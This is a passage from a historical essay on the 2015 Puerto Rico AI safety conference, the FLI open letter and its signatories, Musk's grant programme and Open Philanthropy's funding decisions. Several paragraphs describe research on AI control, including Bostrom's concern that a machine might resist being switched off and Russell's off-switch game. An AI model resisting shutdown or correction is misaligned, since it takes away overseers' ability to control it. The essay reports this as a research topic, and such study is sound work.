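The same four problems appear again in the long-term part of the document, which connects ordinary engineering to Bostrom's concerns. Eurisko had a validity problem when it sank its own ships, because it followed its instructions but its specification was wrong. Armstrong's concrete coffins would be the same failure in a far more powerful system. Control problems range from a self-driving car that must hand the wheel back to its driver to a superintelligence with reasons to resist being switched off. A researcher could work on the near-term problems without believing in the long-term ones.

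Selman's comments to Popular Science show how well the arrangement worked for someone focused on near-term problems. He said he wasn't worried about rebellious algorithms. But AI systems often have fairly high-level goals, and he thought it reasonable to study how to stop them from reaching those goals by doing "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". One worry was that a mortgage company's program might dig so deep into an applicant's data that it broke privacy law. Apart from the scale, this is very close to Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals.

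A fair objection to joining the topics in this way is that solutions for today's systems may not carry over to a machine that can anticipate and resist correction, so a researcher could follow the document faithfully for years without making superintelligence any safer. However, the document's long-term part covers problems that arise only with very capable systems. The document also draws heavily on the work of people who were already studying those problems. MIRI wrote a series of overview papers for the conference, and Soares reports that the document cites MIRI's earlier work extensively. The document was a first sketch of the technical framework that Russell had found missing, and a good part of it came from a group that few academics had taken seriously.

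### What a signature meant

The signatories recommended research that other people could do, and signing did not commit them to anything. The letter contains no promise to pause or slow research, no safety standard and no request that signatories change their own work.

Many readers got a different impression. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) told CNET readers that the experts had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told Popular Science that such coverage alarmed her because FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Later, replying to a think tank that had called the movement's supporters Luddites, FLI wrote that it aimed to ensure that AI research continued.

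The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on safety standards. McMillan's article makes this comparison and rightly calls the 1975 result "much more concrete", although the biologists had a specific experimental technique to regulate. In 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like, so there was less to write rules about.

Oren Etzioni is the clearest example of someone who signed without accepting Bostrom's case. A month before the letter appeared, he published a rebuttal of Musk and Hawking, which the University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) excerpts. He wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and he compared expecting an AI to start acting for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also argued that AI was at a very early stage, with programs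 that could not pass a fourth-grade science test.

His name is nonetheless fifteenth on the printed list of signatories, though signing did not mean he had changed his mind. In 2016 he told GeekWire that the existential risk was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to destroy life on Earth. He also surveyed AI researchers and argued in an article that their answers refuted Bostrom's survey results. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to that article, objects that Bostrom's book did not owe its influence to surveys.

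Etzioni's views are consistent with the letter. Even if machines never develop purposes of their own, people still need to check that they work as intended, and someone who finds current programs crude has good reason to want better verification. Etzioni could sign on those grounds alone. Russell, who was far more worried, could sign the same text, so the signature total includes people with very different levels of concern.

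At least one signatory gave a reason unrelated to superintelligence. Itamar Arel, who ran a company that used deep learning to trade stocks, did not attend the conference but signed the letter soon after reading it. He told McMillan that AI systems would certainly take over more blue-collar jobs, perhaps too fast for society to catch up, and that it was time to put more resources into understanding this.

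When FLI published another letter in 2023, calling for a pause in advanced AI development, two MIT students interviewed a sample of its early signatories about their motives. They reported the results in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper that was not peer reviewed. Similar interviews from January 2015 would be more useful than any count of signatories.

### Who signed, and how many

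AAAI's *AI Magazine* later printed the letter with its earliest signatories and the posts they held. The table shows some of these signatories and whether each is on FLI's list of conference attendees.

| Signatory | Post in 2015 | On the attendee list |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley | Yes |
| Tom Dietterich | Professor, Oregon State; president of AAAI | Yes |
| Francesca Rossi | Professor, Padova; president of IJCAI | Yes |
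| Tom Mitchell | Head of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon | Yes |
| Leslie Pack Kaelbling | Professor, MIT | No |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice University; editor of *Communications of the ACM* | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto and Google | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founders, DeepMind | Yes |
| Dileep George, Scott Phoenix | Co-founders, Vicarious | Yes |
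| Ilya Sutskever | AI researcher, Google | Yes |
| Peter Norvig | Director of research, Google | No (on the committee) |
| Eric Horvitz | Research director, Microsoft | No (on the committee) |
| Yann LeCun | Head of Facebook's AI laboratory | No |
| Guruduth Banavar | Vice president, IBM Research | No |
| Oren Etzioni | Chief executive, Allen Institute for AI | No |

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio signed the letter without attending the conference. Their signatures show that people well beyond the guest list found the letter acceptable, but not that the conference changed anyone's mind. The wording may have been mild enough that these signers agreed with it from the start.

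Conn writes that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed the letter by the end. This seems slightly exaggerated, because about a dozen attendees, including Hanson, Sutton and Walker, are missing from the printed list of signatories, though some of them may have signed later.

FLI released the letter on 11 January, the date of Galef's notice about it, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). That day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories, about as many people as attended the conference. A day later, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. An undated CIO report gave more than 1,000, and FHI's account from early 2015 gave more than 5,000. *AI Magazine* reported nearly 7,000 in its winter 2015 issue. The text of FLI's page for the letter gives over 8,000, while the page's counter stood at 11,251 in September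 2026.

Who signed the open letter matters more than how many did, because anyone could sign. The 7,000 signatories were not all AI researchers. *AI Magazine* found students, artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals among them.

In July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and its figures are easy to confuse with those of the first. Conn's review of the year covers both letters, but the counts it gives, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people, are for the weapons letter. Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig and Etzioni signed both. But calling for a ban on a class of weapons goes much further than recommending research, so support for the weapons letter doesn't measure support for AI safety.

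### A turning point?

Soares gave the most enthusiastic account of the conference. He had arrived expecting to argue with people who did not believe that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. He wrote that July that he instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the conference the turning point, as far as he could tell, and expected that some people would one day see it as the birthplace of the AI alignment field. According to Soares, Musk paid for the grants because he was so impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to the problem.

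Soares was there, and his surprise is some evidence, because he argued about AI risk for a living and should have had a fair idea of what academics usually said. But "many challenges lie ahead" is a much weaker claim than the one he had expected to defend, and people can agree with it while still thinking superintelligence is a distraction.

Selman evidently left with a different impression. Within days of the letter's release, he told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm the public, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem of superintelligence, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Shanahan, who had sat on the intelligence explosion panel, told McMillan that more ordinary worries needed attention within the next few years. Popular Science was hostile to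 talk of superintelligence and may have chosen its quotations accordingly, but Selman and Shanahan were both organisers of the conference.

Selman's later conduct complicates this. By July 2015 he and Russell had both become research advisers to MIRI, which worked almost entirely on superintelligence. Selman may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that MIRI's staff were the few people who should be doing such work. Either way, an eminent computer scientist was now advising a group that the profession had mostly ignored. The conference very likely helped bring this about, which is easier to believe than that it produced a sudden consensus.

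Anthony Aguirre of FLI also remembers the mood as positive and collegial. Eight years later, he gave a reason in Brustein (2023), *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*: "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another." Brustein adds that the 2015 documents don't mention the danger of self-interested technology companies dominating the field. Some of the competition was already visible, though. McMillan reported in January 2015 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were spending hundreds of millions of dollars in a race for better algorithms. The subject may have been awkward to raise with eleven guests from Google and its general counsel on a panel, and the agreement in San Juan was easier to reach because nobody had to give up anything for it.

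Several participants attributed the new interest in AI safety to developments in AI. Selman gave McMillan much the same explanation as in his slides, and added that faster progress made the issue more urgent. In his talk, Tallinn described a lunch at which Hassabis showed him a program that had taught itself to play the arcade game *Breakout* with ruthless efficiency. Tallinn felt he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

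That story depends on a personal connection as well as on deep learning. Tallinn was already looking for AI researchers he could interest in safety when he introduced himself to Hassabis after a talk in 2011, and he then invested in DeepMind. Nine DeepMind researchers had signed the letter by mid-January, and McMillan traces their signatures back to that first meeting. Soares also gives much of the credit to work that began years before the book or the conference, in his case to exchanges at early summits and on blogs.

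## Musk's grant programme and what it paid for

On 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter came out, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. This was about five times the combined annual income of MIRI and FHI. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

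Musk's words in the press announcement are modest evidence of his motives, and he had already been warning people about AI for months. The letter probably explains the form of his gift better than it explains his concern. Until then he had invested in AI companies to watch them, and the letter gave him a group of respectable academics to fund and a list of questions for them to work on.

### The call for proposals

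The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals on 22 January, a week after the pledge, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). The first round would award about $6 million of the $10 million. FLI offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams working for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million for a new institution to study AI policy, according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, about 15% to law, ethics and economics combined, and the rest to education.

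Proposals had to be about making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but near-term work qualified if it was a likely first step. The letter had struck the same compromise, which made it easy to sign. Applicants did not need academic credentials or earlier publications on the subject.

FLI also tried to avoid paying for research that would happen anyway. It wrote that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. In the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a would-be applicant asks whether he may repackage his usual, fairly mainstream AI research for the programme. FLI answered that it would not fund such "fishing for money", and would not renew a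 grant if it had been fooled the first time. This rule is hard to enforce because applicants know far better than reviewers what they would have done without the grant.

### From 300 applications to 37 awards

About 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million, or some $330,000 each, in the 38 days they had to apply. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response overwhelming, and it was large for a subject on which fewer than five people had been working full-time the previous summer. However, a first-round application for a project grant needed only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Many researchers will do that much work for a chance at a grant of this size, so the total is better evidence that academics would consider working on the subject if they were funded than that they had become worried about it.

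Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, read the first-round proposals while considering adding its own money. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff wrote that the proposals were strong overall, but that significantly fewer were very strong than FLI's polling of its reviewers had implied. They attributed the gap to an inherent tension in FLI being both their partner and an organisation asking them for money.

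Reviewers invited roughly the top quarter of applicants, about 75, to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Four of those ten won grants. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

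Around May, Open Philanthropy told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. After the review panel met in late June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, its estimate of the cost of funding all the proposals the panel considered strongest. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. About one applicant in eight received an award, and the programme paid out about 7% of what applicants had originally requested.

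The people involved in the grant programme were closely connected. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and both won grants. Daniel Dewey, who helped administer the competition, worked at FHI, whose director won the largest award. GiveWell disclosed many ties to applicants, including that two of its analysts shared a house with the head of MIRI. FLI used confidential outside reviewers, and such connections would have been hard to avoid in so new a field. But they matter for judging how many newcomers the money brought in, because several winners had been part of the 2014–15 events from the start.

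### Three rules that shaped the result

Musk's money came with the condition that FLI pay it out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund. If the panel chose projects costing $2 million in the first year, and a quarter of that went to one-year projects, the second and third years would cost $1.5 million each, and $1 million of the $6 million would go unspent. The panel could not give the leftover to more three-year projects, because the first year's budget would already be used up.

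Open Philanthropy's grant did not carry this condition, so it could pay for shorter projects. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, also helped stretch one- and two-year budgets over three years. Open Philanthropy later thought that about ten projects would have lost some value without his help. Since it believed the total from Musk was unlikely to rise, this budgeting work may have been one of its more useful contributions.

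The second rule limited overheads, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15% of a grant. Some applicants did not know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate this limit with their universities.

The third was a hint rather than a rule. After hearing from its expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. The call had advertised $100,000 as roughly the minimum for a project grant. The aim was to fund more projects with smaller grants, which makes sense for a programme meant to build a field. But finalists then had to write up to 15 pages for less money than they had expected. GiveWell spoke to several who were considering dropping out for this reason. They stayed, but other strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

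### Why there was so little deep learning

GiveWell suggested that these withdrawals may partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, but this is an informed guess, because it never got to ask the people who withdrew. The explanation fits the spending race among technology companies at the time, when a deep learning specialist could earn more from other work than from spending weeks on a full proposal. FLI also could not afford large computing facilities, though this mattered less in 2015 than it would have a few years later.

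Another likely reason is that many people who cared about long-term safety did not expect deep learning to lead to superintelligence. In his successful proposal on how to set priorities in AI safety, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that very advanced systems would not have "the same architectures we use today". If that was right, it made sense to work on foundations that would apply to any architecture. Several grants paid for mathematical proofs about programs or for abstract models of reasoning agents.

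A few grants did involve deep learning. Fuxin Li won one to study the robustness of image-recognition networks, which make many more mistakes when an image's pixels change too slightly for a human to see. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) lists a $20,000 award for teaching machines human-like concepts, which included work with deep learning.

Deep learning specialists were not prominent among the winners of the first large grant programme for AI safety, which is some evidence that the progress of deep learning was not drawing people into the field by itself. But FLI has not published the rejected applications, so many specialists may have applied and then withdrawn or been rejected.

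### What the money paid for

Of the 37 awards, 32 went to research projects, four to conferences and education, and one to a centre. Research topics included superintelligence, the stability of financial markets, tax policy in an automated economy and human control of autonomous weapons. Bart Selman, who had not been very worried about an AI takeover, won a grant to use computational complexity theory to assess whether superhuman intelligence is feasible and how fast it could arrive.

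Russell's project at Berkeley received $342,727 to study how a machine can serve people's goals when nobody can write those goals down correctly. Russell compares the difficulty to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. One existing approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what they are trying to achieve, usually on the assumption that they act optimally.

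Russell's group turned this into a game between a robot and a person. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* that the robot's only aim is to satisfy the person, but only the person knows what would do so. This gives the robot a reason to keep watching and the person a reason to act in ways that teach it. The group proved that the best behaviour in this game differs from the demonstrations that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

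The group then applied the idea to Bostrom's worry that a machine would resist being switched off. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is +1. If it announces the plan and leaves the off-switch alone, an owner who knows what she wants will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an average of +5. The robot does better by letting her decide because it is uncertain about what she wants. If it were sure of its objective, it would gain nothing by waiting. The result also depends on the owner judging the plan correctly, and a robot that expected her to make mistakes would have less reason to defer to her. The model was a toy one, but it gave a precise answer to a problem that Bostrom had stated in words.

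Owain Evans of FHI received $227,212 to work on programs that infer people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming that people act optimally. A man who wants to get fit may put off exercise every day, and a program that assumed he was acting optimally would conclude that he doesn't care about fitness. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes how Evans's team built false beliefs and procrastination into the program's model of the person. In simple simulated worlds, the program then recovered the correct preferences, while programs that assumed optimal behaviour could be wrong by any amount. The team also asked hundreds of people online to judge the same behaviour, and their judgements were similar to the program's. Evans then began an online textbook to teach the methods to readers who knew mathematics and programming but not AI.

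Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). He wanted a middle way between a machine that needs a person to approve every decision, which becomes slow and expensive, and one that pursues a goal with no oversight. His system would do what it predicted a human operator would tell it to do if consulted. He recognised that the system might predict the operator wrongly, or that the task might be too complicated for the operator to judge. The second problem gets worse as machines become more capable, which makes it one of the main problems in alignment.

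Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president of AAAI, received $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*. She planned to enable mobile service robots to explain their actions. The robots would log what they sensed and did, and software would search the logs to answer a person's questions about why a robot had acted as it did. The person could then correct the robot.

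Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI, also received $200,000, to study how AI systems behave when they encounter something their designers did not anticipate. A program trained to sort images into a thousand classes will assign any image to one of them, even if it belongs to none. With more training data, one standard method in his team's tests became more confident that new kinds of object belonged to familiar classes.

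Dietterich's remedy is to give every object a score for strangeness and raise an alarm above some threshold. The difficulty is where to set the threshold, since nobody has examples of everything strange. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a profile that FLI later updated, describes the method the team presented in 2018. It needs a set of known objects, an unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate α of the fraction of that sample that is unfamiliar. If F(t) is the share of objects scoring below a threshold t, then:

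F_unfamiliar(t) = [F_sample(t) − (1 − α) × F_known(t)] ÷ α

The method subtracts the familiar objects from the sample and uses what is left to set a threshold that no more than 1% of the unfamiliar objects fall below. With enough data, it detects 99% of the unfamiliar objects with high probability, provided α is not an underestimate.

Russell, Evans and Christiano were working on problems that Bostrom had made prominent. Veloso and Dietterich were working on the reliability of ordinary systems, and neither project depended on ideas about superintelligence. The programme was designed to fund both kinds of work.

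The largest award, $1.5 million, was the most the call allowed. It funded a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence under Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had helped to start the events of 2014–15 that led to the grants. FLI described it as a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The award was about a fifth of all the money, the share FLI had planned to spend on policy.

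### The rest of the $10 million

In July 2015 FLI said it planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It is unclear what became of that money. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million for the 37 awards "in the first round", about $500,000 less than FLI had announced. The total may be lower because FLI paid its multi-year grants one year at a time and could reduce or end them after each annual review. If the $6.5 million includes all of Open Philanthropy's contribution, about $5.3 million of Musk's pledge went into the first round, leaving about $4.7 million.

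The phrase "first round" suggests that FLI held at least one more. Open Philanthropy separately gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organise a request for technical research proposals on risks from advanced AI. This may have been a second competition paid for with the rest of Musk's money, but the grant notice does not give the source of the award money. It is safest to credit the pledge with the five or six million dollars that went into the 2015 awards, not the full ten.

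### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half after the projects began. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is unusually frank for a funder's account of its own grant, but it is not independent. The main judgements came from Lempel, who had worked on the grant, and Dewey, who had helped run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff read the text before publication. Dewey stressed that he had little confidence in his ratings because he had not examined the projects in depth.

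To measure the programme's output, Open Philanthropy relied on FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The paper total may include work with little connection to safety. One of the three papers listed by Russell's project is about Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method, and nothing in its title suggests a link to safety. The workshop total may count the same event more than once, since the profiles of Russell, Evans and Dietterich all list the same series of meetings, held in the early summer of 2016. Open Philanthropy used the figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety.

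Dewey's ratings are more informative. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. Six projects were on policy and strategy, and he thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the money. Two more grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme.

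Open Philanthropy also reported that it had become somewhat more worried about academics describing their existing work as AI safety and then carrying on as before, a practice FLI had tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy named no projects and did not estimate how common the practice was.

The decision to spread the money widely probably made relabelling more common, because it kept many of the grants small. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor cannot start much new work with that sum, but can more easily use it to top up research already under way and steer that research slightly towards the funder's interests.

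### How much of the work was additional

Additionality is the share of the funded work that would not have been done without the grant. Open Philanthropy did not calculate it, but its groups allow a rough estimate. Counting only the nine projects that seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise gives 9 ÷ 37, or 24%. This is surely too low, since it assumes that every doubtful project would have happened anyway. Counting everything except the 14 policy and effective altruism projects gives 23 ÷ 37, or 62%, but this treats "somewhat likely" as certain and assumes that the projects nobody described all depended on the grant.

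Giving each group a range is better. The project counts in the table come from Open Philanthropy, except the last, which is the remainder. The percentages are illustrative guesses at the share of projects in each group that depended on the programme.

| Group | Projects | Share that depended on the grant | Extra projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, and unlikely without the programme | 9 | 70–90% | 6.3–8.1 |
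| Particularly good for field growth | 4 | 50–90% | 2.0–3.6 |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | 30–80% | 0.6–1.6 |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | 40–80% | 2.4–4.8 |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | 30–50% | 2.4–4.0 |
| No judgement given | 8 | 30–80% | 2.4–6.4 |
| **All** | **37** | **44–77%** | **16.1–28.5** |

The policy projects get a higher range than the effective altruism projects because Dewey made a weaker claim about them. He would still have been nearly right if only one of the six policy projects would have gone ahead anyway. His judgement about the effective altruism projects applied to the whole group.

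The groups add up to 29 projects, which leaves eight that Open Philanthropy did not describe. The number could be higher because the groups may overlap, as a study of AI policy by someone in effective altruism would fit two of them. If all six policy projects were also among the eight from effective altruism, 14 projects would be without a judgement, but the total would hardly change, at 42% to 77%. The main weakness is in the ratings themselves, because Dewey and Lempel had both worked on the programme and might be inclined to think it had mattered, although they were willing to say that a good part of it had not.

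The answer is even less certain when counting by dollars, because the Oxford–Cambridge centre was one of 37 awards but took about 21% of the money. Whether Bostrom would have found another donor for it therefore matters more than what would have happened to any six or seven ordinary projects. He was by then a best-selling author whom Musk and Gates had recommended, so he might well have found one, though perhaps later and for a smaller centre.

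Some of the work would probably have happened without Musk's money, but later. Open Philanthropy went on to give its own grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and to the summer programme, so both might have received money within a couple of years anyway. Getting the work done a couple of years sooner could still be valuable for a new field.

The same reasoning applies to Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought the competition was very unlikely to fund the extra projects without this money. By 2017 it was less sure. About eight of the winners had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting the other grants. If all eight depended on the money, and about 60% of such projects would not have found support elsewhere, the grant paid for about five extra projects at roughly $240,000 each.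 Six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less confident that they justified the time he had spent.

None of these estimates includes the effects on unsuccessful applicants. About 260 people had thought about what they might contribute but received no grant, and some may have stayed interested in AI safety. GiveWell had worried that rejection would put talented people off the subject, and this was one of its reasons for adding money.

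### Effects on government funders

Research councils and military agencies have far more money than FLI, so persuading one of them to support AI safety could matter more than all 37 awards. In early 2014 Russell expected that winning such support would take several years and require published results first.

Open Philanthropy described one fairly direct link, in which Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the NSF, contacted Russell about a forthcoming call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell argued for including some language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that Munoz-Avila contacted him partly because of the open letter, but did not know whether the grant competition played a role. If this account is right, the letter deserves more of the credit than Musk's money, and an idea from a programme meant for work the NSF would generally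 not support reached an NSF call within about two years. Open Philanthropy's account of the contact is second-hand, and it did not report how much the NSF spent or whom it funded.

The link with DARPA is much weaker. The agency had started a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", the same subject as Veloso's project. Open Philanthropy believed that this might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but had no specific information that one had caused the other. DARPA had its own reasons to want explanations. Soldiers need to know when to trust a machine, and this need had become more pressing as deep learning succeeded and systems that nobody could easily interpret became common.

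## How Open Philanthropy and other funders came in

Musk's pledge paid for a round of awards worth five or six million dollars. The largest philanthropic funder after that was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2024 it had spent about sixty times as much on AI safety as Musk had put into those awards. It therefore matters more whether the 2014–15 events brought Open Philanthropy into the field than what became of FLI's 37 projects. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote in some detail about why he changed his mind.

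### Tallinn and the Leverhulme Trust

Jaan Tallinn had given money to MIRI before *Superintelligence* came out, and he then paid for the Puerto Rico conference. GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation, lists a conversation with him in 2011, three years before the book, among the sources for its work on AI risk. His money is better seen as a cause of the 2014–15 events than as a result of them.

It is harder to tell whether the conference and the open letter influenced the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In December 2015 it awarded £10 million, more than Musk's whole pledge, for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The timing is consistent with some influence from the letter, and Cambridge already had CSER, which had helped organise the conference. But the new centre's subject was much wider than AI safety,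 and universities prepare bids of that size well in advance. Without an account of the trustees' reasons, the date is weak evidence that the letter or the conference had much influence on the award.

### Karnofsky's question

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who admired Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. He describes his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016. The basic logic made sense to him, because he saw no particular reason why a very powerful AI would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and he considered this the most important fact about the subject. He reasoned that if the danger were serious, some community of experts ought to be studying it. He thought the experts were silent probably because they had strong counterarguments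 and were not bothering to reply.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", a system that works out which actions best serve its goal and then takes them. He thought people might instead build "tools", which work out an answer and leave the action to a person, as a route planner does. Friends in technical fields often found this idea intuitive, and no MIRI supporter he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely. That year he published a long critique of MIRI, in which he also complained that it lacked impressive endorsements and achievements.

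Karnofsky lost some of his faith in these silent experts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 his organisation opened an investigation, and by the end of April it had interviewed Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In June, a month before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky wrote that researchers were probably neglecting a problem and that action might already help. If that was right, he hoped to make AI risk a priority.

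### What changed his answer

Karnofsky calls the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Friends in the field gave Karnofsky the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The criticisms he read did not seem compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. The lack of a good reply persuaded him more than Bostrom's argument, which he already knew.

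The Puerto Rico conference was "another major update" for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation when it heard about the conference, and it sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science who advised it. Karnofsky did not read the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was so broad. But after hearing his colleagues' reports, he concluded that he had been wrong to think experts had counterarguments they hadn't voiced. Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that no mainstream field held the relevant expertise. The experts had been silent because the problem did not belong to any particular branch of computer science.

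Karnofsky considered the book's reception and the conference the most important factor in his change of mind, but he also described several others, and the table lists them all. The judgements about each influence in the last column are not his.

| Influence | Period | Did it depend on the 2014–15 events? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with people in machine learning | From 2013 | No |
| Reception of *Superintelligence* | From mid-2014 | Yes |
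| Reports from Puerto Rico | January 2015 | Yes |
| Excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning | 2012–15 | No |
| Growing respect for effective altruism | 2012–16 | Partly |
| More confidence in risky, long-term projects | From about 2011 | No |
| Improvements in how MIRI was run | After 2012 | No |
| A shorter estimate of the time to transformative AI | 2015 | Probably not |

Karnofsky had hoped that people would build AI tools rather than agents, and had guessed that they would generally be able to see how an advanced system reached its conclusions. He had always accepted that he might be wrong on either point, but the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning made him take that possibility much more seriously. Reinforcement learning trains programs to act, so it may make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Both techniques also produce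 systems that are very hard to inspect.

The influence of effective altruism is hard to separate from other influences. Karnofsky had thought that some people in the movement drew extraordinary conclusions from thin arguments. By 2016 he regarded AI risk as a case where they had been right early, so he trusted them more. That trust made him readier to believe their arguments about AI. This reasoning is somewhat circular, and the events of 2014–15 helped start it by making AI risk respectable. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, although he thinks his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor.

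### Three decisions in 2015 and 2016

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority but ranked it below biosecurity, for which it wanted a full-time specialist. AI risk was in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff were already calling the Puerto Rico conference a major update to their views, so Karnofsky's similar statement a year and a half later was not just hindsight.

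The same events also made Open Philanthropy hesitate. Musk had just committed $10 million, and the staff did not know what would be left to fund. Karnofsky feared that the cause was becoming crowded because whatever had just convinced him of its importance had convinced other donors too.

GiveWell published its report on AI risk in August 2015. The staff were unsure whether people who signed the open letter had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, but they saw reason for concern either way. If the signatories had meant to, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. This argument leaves out signatories like Oren Etzioni, who had thought about the danger and rejected it. Under the staff's reasoning, no signature could have lowered their concern, which made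 the letter look like better evidence than it was.

The staff's main practical reservation was that the largest risks were probably decades away, and that later researchers might do the important work once they understood the dangers better. The counterargument was that a mature research field takes years to build and might need to exist well before the systems it studies.

Open Philanthropy had spent much of its time that year on the $1,186,000 grant to FLI's competition, which gave it 37 projects to learn from. Afterwards, it raised the priority of AI risk. It also paid Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, to survey the whole field, and later made him its programme officer for AI risk.

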